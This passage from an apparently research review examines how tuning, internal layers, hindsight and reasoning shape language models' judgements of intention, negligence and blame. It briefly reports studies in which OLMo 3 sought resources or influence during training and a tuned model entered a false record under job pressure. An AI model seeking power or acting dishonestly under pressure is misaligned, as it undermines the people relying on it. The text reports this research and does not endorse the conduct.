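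Gemma-2-27B's intentionality rating for bad side effects, by contrast, rose by 5.00 points, while its rating for good ones fell by 0.68. A general tendency to answer "intentional" would have raised both ratings, so it cannot explain this result.

The general rise has at least two possible explanations. Bill knows what his gadget will do, and a tuned model may treat knowingly causing something as causing it intentionally, in which case the rise would reflect more attention to what the agent believed. Or tuning may have made the models more likely to agree with a question or to pick high numbers. Asking how *accidental* the deaths were would help to tell these apart, because a model that favours high numbers would give a high rating there too. Testing a version in which Bill doesn't know what the gadget does would also help. If the tuned model's rating fell sharply, its high ratings in the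 original version would have depended on his knowledge.

The top of the rating scale also limits how large the gap can be. Gemma-2-9B's average intentionality rating for bad side effects is 9.92, close to the maximum, so it has almost no room to rise. Higher ratings for good side effects would therefore narrow the measured gap, even if the model would also have rated bad side effects higher on a longer scale.

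### Created by tuning or hidden before it?

The small gaps in base models could mean that these models make little distinction between bad and good side effects, or that random answers hide a distinction. Random answers shrink the difference between two averages, as they shrink the belief and outcome weights, and collecting 283 answers per scenario does not undo this.

The base models could have produced the published averages by answering mostly at random. If 85% of base Llama-3.1-8B's answers were random numbers averaging 5.14, and the rest followed the tuned model's averages, the base model would score 5.59 for bad side effects and 5.35 for good ones, which match its published scores. For Gemma-2-27B, the same calculation requires about 94% random answers averaging about 4.5. Random answers would also explain why the base model's two averages differ from the tuned model's in opposite directions,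 since they would pull both toward the middle. The averages alone can't show whether the base models did answer randomly, because the calculation has two adjustable numbers and can fit almost any pair of averages with a smaller gap than the tuned model's.

Stories with obvious answers could help test whether noise explains a base model's missing Knobe effect. The model could rate one story in which Bill builds the gadget in order to kill babies and another in which he has no way of knowing that it is dangerous. If it rated the first far above the second but still gave bad and good side effects nearly equal ratings, noise would be a poor explanation. If it rated both stories about 5, its side-effect ratings would be weak evidence of how it views intention. None of the 80 scenarios can serve as this check because the effect is a side effect in all of them.

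Raimondi and colleagues attribute the near-absence of the effect in base models to the aim of pretraining. Predicting the next token teaches a model which words go together, they argue, but does not enforce consistent moral judgements. They say tuning rewards coherent answers that match human preferences, and so amplifies asymmetries that were already present but suppressed. Elsewhere in the paper, though, they write that tuning *introduces* the bias. If it does, developers could prevent the asymmetry with better tuning data, but if models learn it from human text, almost any training that makes answers more coherent might bring it out.

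Their main evidence comes from the models' hidden states. A *hidden state*, also called the *residual stream*, is the long list of numbers a language model holds at each token after each layer, which later layers use to compute the answer. The researchers averaged these numbers separately over the 40 bad scenarios and the 40 good ones, then took the absolute difference at each layer. The difference was small throughout the base models and large in the middle-to-late layers of the tuned ones. They see this as direct support for a latent asymmetry, but the small difference in the base models fits at least as well with the claim that tuning created the asymmetry. The measured difference would also grow if tuning made the numbers in the hidden state larger overall.

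Other evidence suggests that base models do distinguish good conduct from bad. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) studied seven base models and the instruction-tuned version of each, ranging from 1 to 14 billion parameters. They gave the models phrases to complete, such as "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally", and compared the probabilities of words like "justified" and "wrong". They then looked for *attention heads*, the components that bring in information from earlier tokens, that affected the verdict. To find them, they copied a head's output from one phrase to a slightly different one and checked whether the verdict changed.

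They identified ten such heads in each model. On everyday scenarios from a separate benchmark, ETHICS, removing these heads reduced the models' distinction between acceptable and unacceptable conduct by 37 to 39%, compared with 1 to 3% for ten random heads. The heads were not specific to moral judgement. Five annotators had sorted the test phrases by the kind of standard they involved, and the heads contributed as much to verdicts about prudence, manners, taste and evidence as to moral ones. The ratio of their share for moral phrases to their share for the other kinds was 1.00 with the word "morally" in the prompt and 0.90 without it.

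Liga and colleagues found this general mechanism for evaluation both before and after tuning. A base model therefore has some means of treating "kills babies" as worse than "helps babies". Tuning might add a connection between that evaluation and the rating of intention. This is a guess about how the two results fit together, because the study's phrases didn't test judgements of intention.

### Lessons from other biases

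In *Instructed to Bias*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023) had earlier asked the same question about biases unrelated to morality. They tested the *certainty effect*, people's tendency to favour a sure gain even when a gamble is worth more on average, and *belief bias*, the tendency to accept an argument as valid because its conclusion is believable. They scored each bias by how much more often a model chose the option the bias favours when the prompt contained the feature that misleads people.

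Base models mostly had bias scores near zero, and tuned models scored well above that. The certainty effect rose from 0.03 to 0.29 in Mistral-7B, and belief bias on invalid arguments rose from 0.03 to 0.39 in Google's T5. Results were mixed for a third bias, in which an inferior extra option changes people's choice between two others. The researchers concluded that tuning introduces biases or amplifies existing ones. But a model that cannot follow a syllogism also scores zero for belief bias. The researchers also measured base models by the probability of each possible answer and tuned models by the text they wrote, so the measurement method changed along with the training.

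Two years later, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tried to separate the causes. They distinguished a *latent* bias, a pattern acquired in pretraining, from the *observed* bias in a model's answers. They tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own usual dataset and, separately, on the other's. They ran each combination with three random seeds, which set chance details such as the order of the training examples, and scored the resulting models on 32 cognitive biases.

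Models with the same pretraining resembled one another more than models with the same tuning data did. On a measure of how cleanly groups separate, which runs from −1 to 1, grouping by pretraining scored 0.104 and grouping by tuning data scored 0.028. Both scores are low, so the groups overlapped considerably. The researchers had tuned the models by training only a small set of added weights, which might have limited how far tuning could change a model. But they found the same pattern in fully tuned versions of Llama 2 and Mistral made by other developers.

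Tuning did not always increase bias in this study. In OLMo-7B, the certainty effect score went from 0.00 to −0.13, the reverse of the human tendency, while belief bias on invalid arguments rose from 0.00 to 0.53. These results make the latent account of the Knobe effect more plausible, but the 32 biases studied did not include the Knobe effect. Swapping tuning data between a Gemma model and a Llama model would test the account directly. If Gemma's wide gap comes from its pretraining, the gap should persist after tuning on Llama's data. If it comes from Google's tuning data, it should appear in the Llama model tuned on that data.

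### What layer patching shows

Raimondi and colleagues also tried to remove the Knobe effect by transferring a base model's internal state into its tuned version. The two versions have the same structure, which makes the exchange possible. The procedure, called *layer patching*, works as follows:

1. Run a scenario through the base model and record the hidden state after a chosen layer.
2. Run the same scenario through the tuned model, but replace its hidden state after that layer with the recorded one.
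3. Let the remaining layers of the tuned model finish the computation, and record the rating.
4. Repeat this for all 80 scenarios and subtract the average for good side effects from the average for bad ones.
5. Start again with the next layer, until every layer has had its turn.

Patching the most effective layer reduced the gap from 1.60 to 0.00 in Llama-3.1-8B, from 1.67 to 0.00 in Mistral-7B and from 3.83 to 0.03 in Gemma-2-9B. The researchers conclude that the bias is located in a small set of layers and that replacing the activations at one of them removes it.

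Patching the hidden state after layer 11 replaces the contribution of all of the first 11 layers, not just one, because that state contains everything the later layers receive from them. The patched model is a hybrid of the base model's first 11 layers and the tuned model's remaining layers. A gap of zero in this hybrid shows that the tuned upper layers do not produce the Knobe effect from the base model's hidden state. The effect also depends on something that tuning changed in the first 11 layers. A zero gap does not show that the bias is located in layer 11, or that the other layers play no part in it.

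A zero gap also doesn't show that the hybrid still judges intention, because a model that answers 5 to every scenario or answers at random has a gap of zero too. The paper reports the lowest gap across all layers but not the patched ratings used to calculate it, either by type of side effect or by scenario, so readers cannot tell whether the answers still varied with the story.

Patching may not have simply restored the base model's way of judging. If it had, the gap should have fallen to about the base model's level, which was 0.24 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.51 for Gemma-2-9B. It fell further, to 0.00 and 0.03. Picking the lowest value from dozens of layers could explain part of this. A patched model that gave almost the same number every time would also have a gap near zero.

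To check that patching left the models generally capable, the researchers patched each one at a central layer where the gap was low and ran four standard tests. Average scores fell by no more than about 1.5 percentage points, which rules out a complete breakdown. But larger changes in opposite directions partly cancelled out in the average. The table shows Mistral-7B's accuracy on the two tests where scores changed most: MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether models avoid common misconceptions.

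| Test | Base Mistral-7B | Tuned | Tuned, then patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 59.5% | 53.4% | 59.3% |
| TruthfulQA | 42.6% | 55.9% | 46.1% |

On both tests, patching undid most of what tuning had changed. On MMLU, all three patched models also scored closer to their base versions than to their tuned versions. The patch therefore seems to reverse much of the tuning, and the loss of the Knobe effect may be one of many consequences. This fits the finding that the effect depends on tuning, but weakens the claim that patching removes only that effect.

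A better check would use scenarios in which ratings of intention should differ. Fränken and colleagues report that in the OffTheRails dilemmas, GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 gave higher intention ratings when the harm was an avoidable means to the agent's goal than when it was a side effect. If a patched model kept this difference but rated good and bad side effects alike, the patch would have removed the Knobe effect and little else. If both differences disappeared, the patch would have damaged the model's ability to judge intention.

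### How an outcome can change a verdict through intention

The Knobe effect matters for the balance between belief and outcome because blame depends partly on what the judge thinks the agent intended. If a bad result makes a model rate the agent's intention as worse, the result can increase blame even when the model gives outcomes no direct weight.

A simple formula shows how. Let $R$ be 1 if the act causes harm and 0 if it does not, with the agent's stated belief held fixed. Let $M$ be the model's rating of how far the agent intended harm. Suppose that

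$$M=m_0+kR \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{blame}=aM+cR.$$

Here $m_0$ is the rating of intention when no harm occurs, $k$ is how much harm raises that rating, $a$ is how much blame rises with each point of intention, and $c$ is the direct effect of harm on blame. The outcome weight is the difference in blame between $R=1$ and $R=0$, which is $c+ak$. For example, a hypothetical model with $c=0$, $a=0.5$ and $k=2$ has an outcome weight of 1 point, entirely because harm raises its rating of intention.

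Developers might want a model to base its verdicts more on intentions, which means raising $a$ in the formula. If the model's judgement of intention already depends on the result, raising $a$ also raises the outcome weight. The model could then explain every verdict by citing the agent's intentions and still blame unlucky people more than lucky ones.

The 80 side-effect scenarios do not measure $k$, however, because Bill's beliefs change along with the outcome. When the gadget kills babies, he knows that it will, and in a version with a good side effect he would know about the benefit. A judge who cares only about beliefs could rate the harmful act as more intentional because Bill was willing to accept something terrible. The wider gap after tuning could therefore reflect greater sensitivity to the agent's belief, to the outcome, or to both.

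To separate the effect of Bill's belief from the effect of the outcome, researchers would need a story in which he believes the gadget will kill babies but someone recalls it before it reaches any homes. They couldn't ask whether Bill intentionally caused the deaths, because nobody dies in that version, so they would have to ask something like how willing he was to let babies die. Any difference in the answers between the two endings would then be due to the outcome. Similarly, if a model rates Grace as more willing to harm her friend when the powder turns out to be poison, even though she thought it was sugar in both versions, then the outcome affects the model's moral judgement partly by changing what it infers about her state of mind.

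A finding by Liga and colleagues suggests how such a spillover could arise. When the word "morally" was absent, the heads that affected verdicts on conduct accounted for just as large a share of the effect on phrases in which something good or bad happens to a person. If a model uses the same components to process bad events and bad acts, a bad event might affect its judgement of the person who caused it. Nobody has yet tested this on stories about accidents.

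### Separating the stages of tuning

Raimondi and colleagues compared only the beginning and the end of tuning, and they leave open how much of the Knobe effect comes from supervised tuning on example answers and how much from preference training. Developers usually release just one or two versions of a model, which makes this hard to study. OLMo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, is an exception. Its developers released *checkpoints*, saved copies of the weights, from each stage:

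- the base model
- the model after supervised tuning
- the model after *direct preference optimisation*, or DPO, a form of preference training
- the model after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

Researchers could give the same side-effect scenarios to every checkpoint and calculate how much the gap changes at each training stage. If the gap went from 0.2 in the base model to 1.5 after supervised tuning on example answers and 1.6 after preference training with DPO, supervised tuning would account for nearly all of the increase. If the gap were only 0.3 after supervised tuning and then rose to 1.6, most of the increase would come from DPO. Researchers could use the coffee story in the same way to measure belief weight, outcome weight and their interaction at each stage.

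Measuring every stage is important because later changes can cancel out earlier ones. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) tracked how often OLMo 3 sought things useful for almost any goal, such as resources or influence. The model did so in 25% of 76 tasks after supervised tuning and 38% after DPO. The figure reached 46% partway through reinforcement learning, then fell to about 12% in the final model. Comparing only the first and last of these checkpoints would wrongly suggest that training had steadily reduced the behaviour.

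Studies of other traits suggest that supervised tuning often causes most of the change. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked the opinions of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models on topics such as immigration and abortion, using checkpoints saved throughout both stages of post-training. Training Llama-3-3B on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chat assistant, raised the probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38, mostly in the first tenth of training. Training the same base model on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions, hardly changed neutrality but raised the probability of an answer supporting immigration by 0.15.

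Preference training on a standard dataset usually changed these opinions less. Bhatia and colleagues explain that the preferred and rejected answers in such datasets tend to express nearly the same values, so the model learns little about which values to hold. When they built a dataset whose paired answers expressed different values, preference training did change the models' opinions, though how much depended on the algorithm. By the same reasoning, preference training would change a model's view of accidents only if raters regularly chose between answers that excused the agent and answers that blamed her.

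Results for the older GPT-3 models are less uniform. Itzhak and colleagues found in 2023 that the certainty effect scored 0.24 in an instruction-tuned version and 0.67 in one also trained on human feedback. Belief bias on invalid arguments was already 0.55 in the first version and rose only to 0.65 in the second. So the training stage that matters can differ from one bias to another within the same model family.

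*Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) comes closer to moral judgement. He asked models which option a person in a story should choose, then put the model in that person's place and asked it to act. In one story, a hospital administrator can protect her job by entering a false waiting time. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct sometimes gave in to the pressure in some scenarios. In 19% of those scenarios, it usually took the option it had judged wrong, compared with 10% when he removed the pressure. This increase under pressure was already present after supervised tuning. DPO did not add to it, and reinforcement learning added at most a little.

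He also compared two instruction-tuned models built from the same Llama-3.1 base. Meta's version acted against its judgement under pressure, while the Allen Institute's Tulu 3 showed no detectable gap between judgement and action. Pretraining alone therefore cannot determine this trait. By contrast, Itzhak and colleagues found in 2025 that pretraining was the main influence on cognitive biases. The Knobe effect could follow either pattern, and running the 80 scenarios on these two models would be an easy way to find out.

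Even with a full set of checkpoints, it is hard to tell what caused a change. Each stage uses new data as well as a new training method, so a change after DPO might come from the preferences in the dataset. Each checkpoint also comes from a single training run, and Itzhak and colleagues found that some biases nearly vanished with one random seed and were strong with another. The stages also overlap. The OLMo 3 base checkpoint used in *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) had already trained on reasoning-heavy data. According to *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), the instruction-tuned branch starts from a supervised checkpoint that it shares with the reasoning branch, so it doesn't cleanly separate instruction tuning from reasoning training. That paper also warns that patterns across the stages may be specific to OLMo 3.

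Prompt format can also distort the comparison. When Reblitz-Richardson tested the tuned models without their chat template, the gap between judgement and action in the stories without pressure changed sign in both Allen Institute models, but not in Meta's. Giving every checkpoint the same plain text could therefore make an effect of the missing template look like an effect of training.

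## How knowing the outcome changes judgements of risk and blame

A bad result can increase blame even when it doesn't change what the judge thinks the agent intended. This can happen through *hindsight bias*, the tendency to see an event as more predictable after learning that it happened. After learning that Grace's friend died, the judge may think the poisoning was fairly likely all along. If so, Grace took a serious risk with an unfamiliar powder and should have checked it. The judge then blames her for carelessness, although she did exactly what she does in the version where the powder is sugar.

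This route from outcome to blame has two steps in between. As before, $R$ is 1 if the act causes harm and 0 if it does not. Let $r$ be the judge's estimate of how risky the act was beforehand, and $g$ the judge's rating of the agent's negligence. Suppose that

$$r=r_0+hR,\qquad g=g_0+nr,\qquad \text{blame}=bg+cR.$$

Here $h$ is how much harm raises the estimate of risk, $n$ is how much each point of risk adds to negligence, $b$ is how much each point of negligence adds to blame, and $c$ is again the direct effect of harm. The outcome weight is $c+bnh$. Researchers who measure only blame can estimate this total but cannot separate the direct effect, $c$, from the indirect one, $bnh$. If a story states the risk so clearly that the outcome adds no information about it, $h$ should be zero, and any remaining outcome weight is direct.

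### How people get from a bad result to blame

*Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias* (Kneer and Skoczeń, 2023) reports ten experiments, with 2,043 participants, on how knowing the outcome changes judgements of risk and blame. In the first, 169 people read about Ms Russel, a strawberry farmer who houses her workers beside a river that flooded two years earlier. She has taken precautions against flooding before, but this year she expects no flood and spends the money on the workers' kitchens instead. In one ending, the river stays low all season. In the other, an unexpected downpour floods the lodgings and kills a worker and his two children.

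Each participant read one ending and answered six questions. They judged how likely a flood had been from an objective point of view, and whether Ms Russel had good reasons to expect no flood, which the researchers used as a measure of *subjective* probability. They also judged whether she was aware of a substantial risk (recklessness) and whether she should have been (negligence). The last two questions were about blame and punishment. The fatal ending raised ratings of probability, culpable states of mind, blame and punishment.

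The researchers then used *mediation analysis*, which estimates how much of one factor's effect passes through another. For blame, the main path ran from the flood to subjective probability, then to negligence, then to blame. Subjective probability also affected blame directly. With both ratings taken into account, the flood had no significant remaining effect on blame. For punishment, the two ratings explained only about a third of the flood's effect, and the rest remained significant.

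*Moral luck and the roles of outcome and negligence in moral judgments* (Nobes, Panagiotaki and Martin, 2023) found a similar path with a more violent story. Peter Garmess comes home early and hears noises upstairs, though he knows that his wife and daughter are away. He sees a shadow move in his daughter's room and kills the man inside. In some versions the man is a burglar, and in others he is the daughter's boyfriend, who had keys to the house. Garmess uses a baseball bat in half the versions and a gun in the other half. The researchers asked 300 people, most of them British, to rate him from 0 to 10.

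| Judgement | Extra points when the victim is the boyfriend | Part that runs through perceived negligence | Direct part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punishment | 2.00 | 1.66 | 0.31 (not significant) |
| Blame | 1.12 | 1.68 | −0.59 |
| Wrongness | 1.76 | 1.55 | 0.22 (not significant) |

Perceived intention accounts for the small remainder in each row. By these figures, people rated Garmess about two and a half points more negligent when he had killed the boyfriend, and each extra point of negligence added about two-thirds of a point to his punishment. The negative figure for blame means that, among people who found him equally negligent, those who read that he had killed the boyfriend blamed him slightly less.

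Killing a burglar is also a bad result, so a second experiment, with 241 people, compared Garmess killing the boyfriend with Garmess disturbing a burglar who escaped unharmed. The direct effect of perceived severity on punishment was now substantial. Each extra point of severity added 0.44 points of punishment, of which 0.24 was direct and only 0.12 ran through negligence. For blame, the direct part was 0.07 out of 0.35 and was not significant. Most people seemed to punish only when Garmess was negligent and someone had died. Nobes and Martin (2022), in *They should have known better*, had found the same pattern with a driver who steers through a pile of leaves. When the leaves hid sticks, 3.1% of participants wanted her jailed, compared with 79.8% who wanted her jailed for at least several months when the leaves hid two children.

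A mediation analysis does not establish which rating came first. People might blame Garmess because his victim was innocent, and then call him negligent to justify the blame. The *culpable control model*, developed by the psychologist Mark Alicke and colleagues, explains such data this way. To test it, Nobes and colleagues added versions in which Garmess has no weapon and only calls out, and the startled man falls down the stairs. People gave the unarmed Garmess an average negligence rating of only 1.31, and whether the man died or got away then made no significant difference to any judgement. If outcomes drove blame directly, a death should still have increased it. The test is imperfect because an unarmed man who shouts also does less to cause the death, but it supports the view that perceived negligence comes before blame.

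These results also affect how to interpret experiments that cross belief with outcome. In Cushman's welding story, participants who thought Jenny meant no harm still blamed her more when her partner's hand was burned. Cushman took this as a direct effect of the outcome. Nobes and colleagues point out that the story never mentions any precautions, so readers may have assumed that Jenny took none. Readers do seem to assume carelessness when a story leaves out this information. In the driver study, people who were told nothing about how carefully the driver drove rated her just as negligent as did people who were told she was careless. A version of the coffee story that doesn't say whether Grace checked the tin may therefore measure suspicions that she was careless as well as the weight given to the outcome.

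### When a result is evidence about risk

Raising an estimate of risk after a disaster is not always a mistake. Suppose a judge is unsure whether the yearly chance of a flood was 10% or 40%, and thinks the two equally likely. Before learning the ending, the judge's best estimate is 25%. A flood is four times as probable if the higher figure is right, so after a flood the higher figure has a probability of 80%, and the best estimate rises to

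$$0.8\times 40\%+0.2\times 10\%=34\%.$$

After a dry season the same calculation gives 22%. Two judges who reason perfectly would differ by 12 percentage points because they read different endings. A judge who knew from the start that the chance was 25% would learn nothing about it from either ending, so any increase in that judge's estimate after the flood would be an error.

The size of a rational change therefore depends on how uncertain the judge was beforehand and on what the outcome reveals. A flood may show that the river was more dangerous than the judge had thought, but that doesn't mean Ms Russel could have known. Negligence concerns the evidence she had, so the outcome should affect blame only if it reveals something about that evidence, such as warning signs she probably saw. In Kneer and Skoczeń's fatal ending, nobody foresaw the downpour, so it is hard to see how the flood could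 count against her. Yet the outcome affected blame through the rating of her own reasons, not through the rating of objective probability.

However, part of the gap between the two groups could be sound inference. Besides giving the result, the other ending mentions that the river's water supply was low all season, which gave its readers a legitimate reason to think a flood unlikely that year.

Kneer and Skoczeń argue that the outcome effect is a bias because it shrinks when the same people see both endings and can consider whether the outcome should matter. *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning* (Almeida, Nunes and colleagues, 2023) summarises that experiment and reports small effects for everything except blame and punishment. This pattern is consistent with bias, but a rational judge might show it too. Someone who sees both endings may conclude that they differ only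 by chance, so neither is evidence about Ms Russel. The exception for blame is also awkward for Kneer and Skoczeń's argument, because they count the outcome effect on blame as a bias and only the effect on punishment as something people endorse.

Nobes and colleagues suggest that people may be responding rationally to outcomes, updating their view of an agent's care as they get new information. Philosophers also disagree about whether hindsight bias is irrational, and Brian Hedden titled a 2019 article *Hindsight bias is not a bias*.

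Kneer and Skoczeń also tested three ways to reduce the effect. Asking people to estimate the risk before they learned the outcome helped somewhat, as did asking them to imagine other outcomes. Having an expert state the actual risk worked best. The expert's statement is useful whichever explanation is right, because it removes the uncertainty that makes updating reasonable. If a person or a model accepts the expert's figure and still calls the unlucky agent more negligent, rational updating about the risk can't explain the difference.

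### Four chat models from 2023

Almeida and colleagues gave two of these experiments to GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Llama 2 Chat 70b and Gemini Pro. These 2023 models are now mainly of historical interest, but the comparison covers every step from probability to punishment. The researchers requested 100 responses from each model in each experiment and told the models to give numbers without explanation, so the results are for direct answers with no chain of thought.

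In the first experiment, each run included only one ending. The model estimated the chance of a flood, then received its estimate along with the ending and answered the six questions. In the human version, the two groups' initial estimates did not differ, but their later ratings differed on everything except recklessness. The largest effect was a Cohen's $d$ of 0.83.

The ending significantly affected all six ratings for GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 Chat. For Gemini Pro, it significantly affected only the ratings of objective probability ($d=3.00$) and subjective probability ($d=2.70$). The significant effects across the four models ranged from $d=1.43$ to $d=5.97$.

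In the second experiment each run saw both endings and rated both, without giving an estimate first.

| Model | Valid responses, one ending | Ratings the ending changed | Valid responses, both endings | Ratings that differed between endings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 99 | all six | 99 | blame and punishment |
| Claude 2.1 | 77 | all six | 86 | all but objective probability |
| Llama 2 Chat | 54 | all six | 90 | all, with the possible exception of subjective probability |
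| Gemini Pro | 28 | the two probabilities | 27 | none |

GPT-4 came closest to the human pattern. When it could compare the endings, it rated the objective probability of a flood at 50% for both in all 99 valid runs, and it rated Ms Russel's negligence and recklessness about the same in each. But it gave her significantly more blame and punishment when people died. In the formula, the comparison seems to have removed $h$, the effect of harm on estimated risk, and left a direct effect $c$. If the test had included only the negligence question, GPT-4 would have seemed to ignore luck.

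When Claude 2.1 saw both endings, the outcome's effect on its negligence ratings fell from $d=5.77$ to $1.73$, but the effect on blame rose from $4.47$ to $6.37$ and the effect on punishment from $2.86$ to $5.62$. In Llama 2 Chat, every effect grew except the one on subjective probability. People who see two endings side by side often treat the agents alike, but these models may have treated the contrast as a cue to rate them differently. Only the first experiment asked for an estimate beforehand, so comparing the two experiments does not isolate the effect of seeing both endings.

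### Why the effects look so large

The models' values of $d$ exaggerate how much more they responded to the outcome than people did, because $d$ divides the gap between two averages by the spread of the individual ratings, and the models' ratings varied less. In the first experiment, the average standard deviation was 0.88 for models and 1.62 for people, so the same one-point gap gives a $d$ of about 1.14 for an average model and 0.62 for people.

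Much of Claude 2.1's $d$ of 5.77 for negligence must come from how similar its answers were to one another. At the average human spread, a $d$ that large would need a gap of more than nine points, but a scale from 1 to 7 allows only six. A rough correction is to assume that every model had the average model spread and multiply the effects by 0.88/1.62, the ratio of that spread to the average human one. This turns the range of 1.43 to 5.97 into about 0.8 to 3.2. The smallest significant model effect would then be about the size of the largest human effect, and the largest model effect would still be nearly four times the size of that human effect.

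The spread also depends partly on the temperature setting, which Almeida and colleagues chose for each model after a few trial runs. They used 1.2 for GPT-4 and lower values for the others. A higher temperature would probably have made the answers more varied and reduced $d$, even if the averages stayed the same. Outcome weight avoids this problem because it does not divide by the spread.

Another weakness is the number of discarded responses. Only 28 of Gemini Pro's 100 responses were valid in the first experiment, or about 14 for each ending if they were evenly divided. The lack of a significant effect on its blame ratings is thus poor evidence that it judged the two endings alike, and the researchers suspect that the model was not responding to the task properly. Llama 2 Chat's estimates of the flood risk differed between the two groups by $d=0.60$ before it had seen either ending. This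 difference could be due to chance or to the exclusions. If the model gave unusable answers more often after one ending than after the other, the remaining runs in the two groups might have differed from the start.

Almeida and colleagues doubt that memorisation explains why models resemble people on this task, because the human study was so recent. But Kneer and Skoczeń had put a version of the study online in March 2021, before its journal publication. The story may have been in the models' training data, though memorising the human result would not explain why the models showed much larger effects than people did.

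These results don't show which stage of training produced the outcome effects. Developers had trained all four models on human feedback, and the study included no base models. Almeida and colleagues suggest that the models' shared architecture makes them exaggerate human effects and vary less than people do. But the data fit equally well with the explanation that all four were tuned to produce answers people prefer. To separate the two explanations, researchers could give the flood story to a base model and its tuned version and compare the change in rating points at each step. If the probability rating rose equally in both models but the blame rating rose less in the base model, that would suggest that tuning had strengthened the link from risk to blame.

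### Lessons that agents write after bad luck

A newer study, *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026), examined AI agents that write themselves notes after each job and read them before the next one. An agent that makes a good choice but has bad luck may write a note advising against that choice. This is *outcome bias*, which means judging a decision by its result instead of by the information available at the time. The bias concerns the quality of decisions, and the experiment did not measure moral blame, since nobody in it suffers harm or deserves punishment.

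Nakayashiki built 256 small synthetic worlds, each with a routine task and two tools for doing it. In one world, the task is to export sales records, and one tool has succeeded in 202 of its last 240 runs and the other in 145 of 240. Nakayashiki scripted a previous run with one of the tools and assigned it either a success or a temporary failure. A model read an account of that run and wrote a lesson from it. A fresh session of the same model then chose a tool for the next run, given the full record of both tools, the result of the previous run, and either the lesson or an irrelevant note.

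One more failure is weak evidence about a tool with such a long record. In the sample world, it lowers the better tool's success rate from 84.2% to 83.8%, still above the worse tool's 60.4%. Nakayashiki designed every world so that the better tool stayed better after any single result.

Eleven models from 2026 gave 90,084 valid answers. After a chance failure of the better tool, models given the lesson from that failure chose the worse tool in 11.6% of cases, compared with 0.4% for models given an irrelevant note. After a success of the better tool, the rate was 0.1% with either note. The lesson increased the effect of bad luck by 11.2 percentage points. When the worse tool succeeded by chance, the lesson from that run made almost no difference to the next choice.

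Some of this effect may be reasonable updating rather than bias. In the half of the worlds that stated that failures were independent one-off events, the effect was 4.2 percentage points. In the other half, where the record did not mention this, it was 18.1 points. There, a tool's recent failure could be a good reason to think it was still broken, so only the 4.2-point effect is clearly an error. Even in the second half, however, the lesson contained no evidence about the tools that the model had not already been given.

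When its memory held a lesson from a failure, Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool 39.1% of the time, while Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did. One lesson by Claude Opus 5.5 described a single failure as "expected variance". The experiment can't link these differences to a training stage, because the models come from different companies and none is a base model. It also didn't compare thinking on with thinking off. Each model wrote its own lessons, so a high rate could come from bad advice or from applying reasonable advice too widely. In some examples, the lesson recommended switching tools after an error within a run, and in the next session the model switched before anything had gone wrong.

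The instructions for writing lessons may have caused part of the problem. They came from ReasoningBank, an existing memory system for agents, which uses one after a success and another after a failure. The failure version tells the model to work out why the run failed and how to prevent a repeat, which assumes that something was wrong with the decision. Nakayashiki tested two changes. The first added a three-sentence note telling the model to judge the decision only by what was known beforehand and not to treat a single outcome as proof that the decision was right or wrong. The second used the same instruction after successes and failures and allowed the model to write that nothing needed to change.

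The table shows how often models chose the worse tool after the better one had failed by chance. It covers all eleven models together and the six for which the experiment detected an effect.

| Model | Original instruction | With the decision-quality note | Same instruction for both results | Irrelevant note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eleven models | 11.6% | 7.5% | 3.1% | 0.4% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
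| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% | 0.0% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% | 0.0% |

The decision-quality note eliminated the errors in Gemini 3.8 Flash but had no effect on those in Mistral Large 4. Under the rule Nakayashiki set in advance, the note reduced harm in three of the six models and the single instruction reduced it in five. These results come from one day of runs that nobody has yet replicated, and the study's reviewers were language models. The experiment tested both changes only with failures that gave the agent no reason to change its choice. An agent should do so when a tool really has broken, and an instruction that discourages it from learning from one bad result might make it slower to notice the fault.

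## What written reasoning changes in judgements of responsibility

Reasoning before a verdict could shift the balance between belief and outcome in either direction. If a model writes "Grace thought the powder was sugar" before it rates her, that sentence is part of the text it bases the rating on, which could increase the weight it gives her belief. It may also misread fewer stories, which would raise its measured belief share even if its values stayed the same. But it may instead start from the friend's death, trace it back to Grace and identify precautions she could have taken, such as asking whose powder it was. That would raise outcome weight, because when the friend is unharmed there is no death to trace and less reason to look for precautions.

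These predictions differ most clearly on accidents and failed attempts. Suppose the invented model with ratings of 1, 3, 5 and 7, and a belief share of 0.67, starts to reason before it answers. If reasoning draws attention to belief, the rating might fall to 2 for the accident and rise to 6 for the attempt, giving a share of 0.83. If it draws attention to harm, both ratings might become 4, giving a share of 0.50. Raising all four ratings by the same amount would leave the share unchanged, so a finding that reasoning increases blame supports neither prediction unless the study also shows which cases the model judged more harshly.

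The first prediction has some support from research on people. Patil and Trémolière (2021), in *Reasoning supports forgiving accidental harms*, found that participants who were more able or more willing to reason condemned accidental harm less severely. But the study compared different people, who may differ in other ways, such as how carefully they read the stories. With a language model, researchers can compare the same judge with and without reasoning by turning its thinking on and off.

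### Patients who contribute to their own illness

In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) compared judgements of responsibility from the same language models with thinking on and off. They adapted their stories from an earlier study of people. In these stories, two patients need a kidney transplant, and whoever misses out will probably die within a year. The patients are alike except that Patient B drinks heavily, abuses drugs, smokes or eats badly, which can contribute to kidney failure. B either stops or continues after the diagnosis. Patient A then gets the kidney because of B's behaviour.

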